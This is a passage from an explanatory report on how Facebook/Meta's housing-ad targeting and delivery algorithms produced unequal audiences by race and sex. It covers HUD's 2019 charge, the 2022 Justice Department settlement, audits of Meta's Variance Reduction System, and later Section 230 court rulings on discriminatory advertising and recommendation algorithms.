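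These terms achieved much of what Sylvain wanted for ad targeting, and Facebook accepted them while its claim to immunity was still undecided. They did not require Facebook to change the system that chose which eligible users would see an ad.

### HUD's charge and the problem of delivery

That system was central to HUD's *Charge of Discrimination*, issued on March 28, 2019. A charge is a formal accusation that follows a finding of reasonable cause, and HUD had not yet proved its allegations. HUD distinguished the "eligible audience", the users who fit an advertiser's targeting, from the "actual audience", the users to whom Facebook then chose to show the ad.

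HUD's allegations about targeting largely repeated earlier ones, with some new details. Advertisers could exclude "foreigners" or people interested in "Hijab Fashion", and a map tool let them exclude a neighborhood by drawing a red line around it. Lenders once marked minority neighborhoods on maps and refused mortgages to their residents, a practice known as redlining.

The allegations about delivery went further than anything in Sylvain's essay. HUD alleged that Facebook considered users' sex, and close proxies for the other protected traits, when it predicted who would respond to an ad. The proxies could include the pages people visited, the apps they had, where they went during the day and what they bought. Facebook also charged different prices for reaching different users. HUD quoted Facebook's explanation to advertisers that if there were "more and cheaper opportunities among men than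 women", it would automatically spend more of the budget on men.

For example, suppose a landlord advertises an apartment to every adult in a city and offers to pay $1 per click. Facebook's system predicts that a typical man has a 3 percent chance of clicking and a typical woman a 2 percent chance, so showing the ad is worth 3 cents for the man and 2 cents for the woman. If a rival advertiser's ad is worth 2.5 cents for either of them, Facebook shows the apartment ad to the man but not to the woman. The ad goes mostly to men, although the landlord didn't ask for this and the predictions differed by only one percentage point. Facebook's real auctions also took ad quality into account, and its predictions varied from person to person.

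According to HUD, a landlord who noticed this could not easily correct it, because Facebook's system generally would not deliver an ad to people it predicted were unlikely to respond, even if the advertiser specifically wanted to reach them.

HUD did not mention Section 230 in the charge, but its account of how Facebook delivered ads weakened Facebook's defense under that law, because the landlord in the example had asked for the ad to be shown to everyone. Facebook could still argue that deciding who sees someone else's ad is an ordinary publisher's decision of the kind *Zeran* protected. HUD would also have to show that the unequal audience violated the Fair Housing Act, which is harder when no one deliberately chose that audience.

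### Testing who sees the ads

Facebook responded that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Within days, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) presented such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*, which reported on hundreds of ads they had bought on Facebook for more than $8,500. They ran ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content. If the ads then reached different audiences, neither the targeting nor competition from other advertisers could explain the difference.

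Facebook reported the sex and location of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the team used location to infer race. They took North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race, and divided the state's main media markets into two groups. They then uploaded a target audience of white voters from one group of markets and Black voters from the other, so the market where someone saw an ad indicated their race. They repeated the housing ads with the groups reversed, in case location was causing the difference.

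The differences were largest for job ads. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi jobs. The housing ads varied by price and by whether the home was for sale or rent. Their audiences ranged from about 51 percent Black for cheap houses for sale to about 72 percent Black for luxury rentals. The researchers found little difference by sex in the housing ads, so the apartment example above illustrates the mechanism, not their result.

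People's reactions to the ads might have caused these differences. For example, men might have clicked on an ad more often, leading Facebook to show it to more men. To test this, the team ran ads with pictures that were 98 percent transparent, so people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still showed the ads with stereotypically masculine pictures to more men than the ads with stereotypically feminine ones. Its software was evidently classifying the images and predicting who would be interested before users had reacted.

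Ali and colleagues tested only their own ads, so they could not say how housing ads in general were delivered. They also did not match Black and white users by income, which could matter when the homes differ in price. Two of the six authors worked at Upturn, a nonprofit that had sought to file a brief supporting the *Onuoha* plaintiffs, but the design did not depend on trusting them because Facebook supplied the delivery figures. The results were good evidence that Facebook's system could produce unequal audiences by itself, though they did not prove that any particular audience was illegal.

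Later that year, many of the same researchers tested whether Special Ad Audiences had fixed the problem with the lookalike tool. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave Facebook lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men. They used each list to create both a Lookalike Audience and a Special Ad Audience, and showed both groups the same ad for Google's search engine. When the list contained only men, the Lookalike Audience was more than 99 percent male, and the Special Ad Audience, which was created without using gender, was still more than 95 percent male.

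Race was harder to measure because Sapiezynski and colleagues did not know the race of most people in the audiences. They checked how many voters from separate lists of about 900,000 Black and 900,000 white North Carolinians appeared in each audience. A Special Ad Audience based on Black voters included about 62 percent of the voters Facebook could reach on the Black list and 12 percent of those on the white list. The researchers called the racial results suggestive rather than conclusive.

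They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. Facebook had removed the traits it promised to remove, but its software could infer much of the same information from people's behavior. This exposed a weakness in a rule HUD had proposed in August 2019, which would have let a company defeat a disparate impact claim by showing, among other things, that its model did not rely on close proxies for protected traits. A company might have passed that test by checking each input separately, even if the model as a whole sorted people by sex.

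### The 2022 complaint and settlement

Facebook chose to have HUD's charge decided in federal court, so the case went to the Justice Department. The two sides agreed to extend the deadline for a lawsuit while they negotiated. On June 21, 2022, the government sued the company, by then called Meta, and filed a settlement the same day.

The US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) set out three theories. The first, trait-based targeting, concerned the categories advertisers had used to include or exclude people. The department disputed Facebook's claim that "multicultural affinity" did not track race, quoting a Facebook executive who said in 2016 that the company had a cluster "that knows who is in the African American demographic". It also alleged that the 2019 changes had not fully worked, because in April 2021 advertisers could still target credit ads with options that Facebook claimed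 to have prohibited.

The second theory concerned lookalike targeting. The department used the 99 and 95 percent figures from the Special Ad Audience test, and alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected traits from the software's inputs would not be enough.

The third theory concerned delivery, which the government had tested itself. It took real ads for single-family homes in two neighboring towns in the New York area, one more than 60 percent Black and the other more than 90 percent white. It aimed them at equal numbers of Black and white users who lived nearby and were similar in income, sex and age. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times, disproportionately showing homes in the mostly white town to white users and homes in the mostly Black town to Black users. Because the users were matched on income, the government could rule out income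 differences as an explanation, which Ali and colleagues had not done. The government called the difference in delivery substantial and highly statistically significant but did not publish the percentages, so outsiders could not judge its size.

The department added that past discrimination could continue through the data. People whom landlords had excluded from their ads before 2019 never had a chance to click on them. Facebook's software could wrongly treat their lack of clicks as a lack of interest and show them fewer housing ads later.

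The department alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact under each theory. Intent was harder to establish for delivery than for targeting. Facebook had deliberately offered advertisers a button to exclude women, but for delivery it had given its software data about protected traits and used the software to find what predicted a click. The department argued that doing this knowingly, without safeguards, was intentional discrimination. A court might have rejected that argument, leaving the government to rely on disparate impact.

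Meta settled the case before a court decided it. In the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. It also agreed to keep the 2019 limits on targeting and to give the government 30 days to object before adding any new option for housing advertisers. If the two sides could not agree on an option, Meta would need the court's approval. The agreement covered ads for mortgages, home insurance and appraisals as well as homes, and required Meta to train some of its engineers and managers in fair housing law.

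To address ad delivery, Meta promised to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The settlement would last four years if Meta and the government could agree on how well the system should perform. Otherwise, it would lapse at the end of 2022 and the government could go back to court.

Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most that the Fair Housing Act then allowed, but the required changes to its ad system mattered far more. The penalty equaled roughly half a minute of the company's 2021 advertising revenue, which was about $114.9 billion.

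The judge approved the agreement on June 27, 2022. It settled the case without deciding any question of fact or law except jurisdiction and venue. Facebook had by then changed its ad tools twice under legal pressure, but none of these cases had produced a ruling on whether Section 230 protected the tools.

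## The settlement in practice and later Section 230 rulings, 2023 to 2026

On January 9, 2023, the Justice Department announced that it had agreed with Meta on performance targets for the Variance Reduction System (VRS), so the settlement would run its full four years. The targets were based on the results of Meta's ad delivery, an approach Sylvain had favored in 2021.

### How the VRS works

The VRS compares the people who could have seen a housing ad with the people who did. Under the US Department of Justice settlement, the eligible audience includes only users who saw an ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Meta weights each user by the number of ads they saw in that time, so people who rarely use Facebook count for little. If an eligible audience consisted of one woman who saw 300 ads and one man who saw 100, the baseline would be 75 percent women.

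Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not ask for their race, so it estimates race or ethnicity from surname and ZIP code, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method gives a probability for each group, and Meta assigns a user to a group only if the probability exceeds 50 percent. Meta uses the results only as group totals, with random noise added so that nobody can work out an individual's race.

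Once the ad is running, Meta regularly compares each group's share of the impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on someone's screen, with that group's share of the baseline. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose women and men each make up 50 percent of the eligible audience in the baseline, but women receive 35 percent of the impressions and men receive 65 percent. The variance is ½ × (|0.50 − 0.35| + |0.50 − 0.65|) = 0.15, or 15 percent. To match the baseline, 150 of every 1,000 impressions would have to go to women instead of men.

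Meta reduces the variance by changing the advertiser's bids. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid for a particular viewer. In the earlier example, the apartment ad was worth 2 cents when the viewer was a woman and lost to a rival worth 2.5 cents. If the VRS raised the bid for her by 30 percent, the ad would be worth 2.6 cents and would win. The VRS could also narrow the gap by lowering the bid for men until the ad lost those auctions too.

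The software picks the adjustment using the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race, but it has learned from past data which adjustment tends to shrink the gap. This presumably works because the summary correlates with sex and race, as did the data behind Special Ad Audiences.

### The targets and the reviewer's reports

Meta had to keep variance at or below 10 percent for a set percentage of housing ads, called the "coverage", and at or below 5 percent for a lower percentage. These targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same until the end of the settlement. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions did not count.

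Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the independent reviewer and paid for its work, with the government's consent. The table combines figures from Guidehouse's first and fifth reports, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
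|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had compiled, which makes the match weaker evidence. Guidehouse had no data on individual users and ran no ads of its own, but it tested Meta's software on made-up users and ads. Those tests could reveal errors in the method but not in the real totals.

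In one of those checks, Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented data 30 times. Because of the privacy noise, the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent. On average the noise raised the variance from 5.0 to 6.7 percent, which would make Meta's results look worse than they were. In 2024 Guidehouse identified circumstances in which noise could make the results look better instead, and found that some samples of the eligible audience were too small. It concluded that neither problem was large enough to affect compliance.

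The 10 percent threshold also has a weakness, because an ad can stay within it without reaching anyone in a small racial group. For race, the formula combines four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and everyone else. In a city where African Americans make up 8 percent of the baseline, an ad that reached none of them could have a variance of only 8 percent and pass.

### The 2025 audit

Imana, Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova, who had also worked on the 2019 ad delivery tests, examined the VRS from outside Meta. They needed to run the same ad with and without it, but Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads, which switches the VRS on. They instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and labeled one copy of each as housing. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, to audiences of North Carolina voters balanced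 by race and sex. As in the 2019 tests, the researchers inferred viewers' race from their location.

They made 36 comparisons, 18 by race and 18 by sex. The variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 cases without the VRS, but with it fell below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 cases without the VRS, so Meta's high scores for sex may owe less to the VRS than its scores for race.

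The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that used the VRS. This method assumes the VRS works, which makes the results for those ads look better. Even so, ads as different as golf and hair products reached similar racial audiences once the VRS was on, so the VRS was counteracting the effect of the ads' content.

With the VRS on, however, the ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02 percent more per person reached. For the hair product ad, which would otherwise have gone disproportionately to Black women, both groups lost viewers in four of six comparisons. Researchers call this "leveling down," meaning that the gap narrows because one group loses access while the other gains nothing. The two copies of each ad went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, so they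 may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

The settlement allowed leveling down because it set no minimum for the number of people an ad reached. It also counted impressions rather than people. Suppose an apartment ad with a 50 percent female baseline appears once to each of 500 men and ten times to each of 50 women. Each sex receives 500 impressions, so the variance is zero, although ten times as many men as women have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommended measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

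The targets also gave equal weight to all ads above the minimum size. At the 10 percent threshold for race, Meta could miss the standard on 19 percent of ads, even if those were the largest. To estimate what share of impressions that could involve, the researchers used a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19 percent received 78.9 percent of the impressions. The researchers had no evidence that Meta was neglecting large housing ads, only that it could have done so and still met the target.

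*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the nonprofit Upturn based on the audit, notes that the VRS does not address disability, national origin, or discrimination against people with a particular combination of traits. For example, an ad shown only to white women and Black men could look balanced by sex and by race, even though no Black women saw it.

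Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the VRS beyond housing, and the company later applied it to employment and credit ads. The audit found that the VRS had a much weaker effect on those ads. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they labeled it as employment or credit, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without the VRS. Meta had no binding targets for employment and credit ads, which may explain the difference.

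The researchers also tried a simpler method, splitting a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in every group than a single VRS campaign with the same total budget. So the VRS's higher costs were not necessary for a more balanced audience. But the simpler method would require Meta to assign individual users to groups by estimated race and direct spending at each group. That would give up some of the protection in the settlement, which limited the use of estimated race to aggregate measurement.

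### After the settlement's term

The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026, which would end court oversight and Meta's duty to meet the targets. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated on May 21, 2026, still listed the targeting limits. Housing advertisers also could not exclude people by interest or location and had to include everyone within at least 15 miles of a chosen place. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' published policies, reported that only two of 39 sentences on a Meta page about these ad categories changed between June 28 and August 1, and that the page still covered housing.

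The developer guide doesn't mention the VRS, so it doesn't show whether Meta kept the system. Outsiders can easily check the targeting limits because an advertiser who tries to exclude a group gets an error message. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the VRS has changed their bids, but researchers could rerun the audit's paired ads to see whether the housing label still makes a difference.

Federal pressure on Meta to keep the VRS had weakened by early 2026. In January 2023, *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices*, published in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, predicted that the federal consumer finance regulator would use the VRS targets as a "roadmap" for examining targeted advertising. HUD also restored its 2013 disparate impact rule that year, after a court had blocked a narrower version adopted in 2020. But in April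 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and in January 2026 HUD proposed removing its disparate impact regulations.

The Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows private plaintiffs to bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The change matters most for ad delivery, where intent is hard to prove. Private plaintiffs also have less access to evidence than HUD, which can investigate before anyone files a lawsuit.

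### Rulings on discriminatory advertising

While the VRS was operating, courts ruled on whether Section 230 protected Facebook's ad tools. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother, alleged that when she and a white friend sat side by side and searched for housing on Facebook with the same criteria, the friend saw more ads, for homes in places Vargas would have preferred. A federal trial court dismissed the case in 2021, partly because it considered Facebook's tools neutral and the company therefore immune.

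The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2023. Relying on Roommates.com, it held that, on the facts alleged, Facebook had helped develop the unlawful content by creating the targeting categories and using its own software to sort people into them. This reasoning is close to the Justice Department's 2018 argument and strongly supports Sylvain on his main example. The ruling let the case continue but did not find that Facebook had discriminated. It was also unpublished, so it does not bind other courts.

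A California appeals court went further that September in *Liapes v. Facebook*. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, alleged that Facebook had violated California's civil rights law by keeping insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. She challenged both the tools that let advertisers select people by those traits and the system that delivered the ads. The law generally requires intentional discrimination, and the court found her allegations sufficient because Facebook had allegedly used age and sex directly. It also rejected the Section 230 defense because Facebook had allegedly contributed to what made the ads' distribution unlawful.

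*Liapes* is a published decision, so California trial courts must generally follow it. It supports Sylvain's view of targeting and extends it to ad delivery. It is less helpful to a plaintiff whose only evidence is that an ad reached an unequal audience, because Liapes alleged that Facebook had built age and sex into its system.

A case about college ads raises the delivery question more directly. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in the local court of Washington, D.C. It alleged that Meta disproportionately showed ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users, even when the advertisers had not asked it to. Researchers had already found evidence of racial bias in Meta's delivery of education ads. In July 2025, the court let the lawsuit proceed despite Meta's Section 230 defense. The ruling supports applying Sylvain's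 argument when the platform, not the advertiser, chooses who sees an ad, but a trial court's preliminary ruling carries little weight in other courts.

### Recommendations and product design

Courts have been more divided about software that recommends users' posts. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families alleged that Facebook's software directed Hamas content to people likely to be interested in it. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims because matching content with readers is part of publishing. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that Facebook conveys a message of its own when it suggests a friend or a group. The majority's reasoning is Meta's best authority on ad delivery and goes against Sylvain's argument.

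The Supreme Court took up a similar question in *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. In May 2023 the Court declined to decide how Section 230 applied, because the family's claims appeared too weak to succeed anyway. That outcome fits Keller's point that removing the immunity does not give a plaintiff a valid claim.

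The Third Circuit then broke with the *Force* approach in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The Supreme Court had recently indicated that a platform's curation is its own expression under the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that such curation is therefore also the platform's own speech under Section 230, so TikTok was not immune for recommending the video. The ruling goes further than Sylvain's argument required, because it covers ranking unrelated to discrimination. It also revives Keller's concern about services whose whole purpose is ranking, although the court noted that Anderson had not searched for the video.

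The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, took the opposite view in February 2025. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's design had helped radicalize the killer. The court held that she could not avoid Section 230 by calling the software a defective product, because her claims depended on the harmful posts it displayed.

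That reasoning is harder to apply to a housing ad. The plaintiffs in *Force* and *M.P.* objected to content that people had seen, while a person excluded from a housing ad's audience objects to not being shown the ad. The ad may be lawful, and Meta could stop discriminating without removing it. A court that accepts this distinction could follow *M.P.* and still let a case about ad delivery proceed.

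Lawsuits over social media addiction have tested how far courts will separate design from content. In November 2023, a federal judge in Oakland, California, considered the platforms' features one by one. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks, which companies could fix without changing what users posted, but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and over algorithms that promoted compulsive use. The ruling therefore supported Sylvain's general argument about design only in part.

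The states' addiction case against Meta went to trial in the same city in 2026. The trial ended on August 26, when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). The settlement did not resolve which design claims Section 230 allows.
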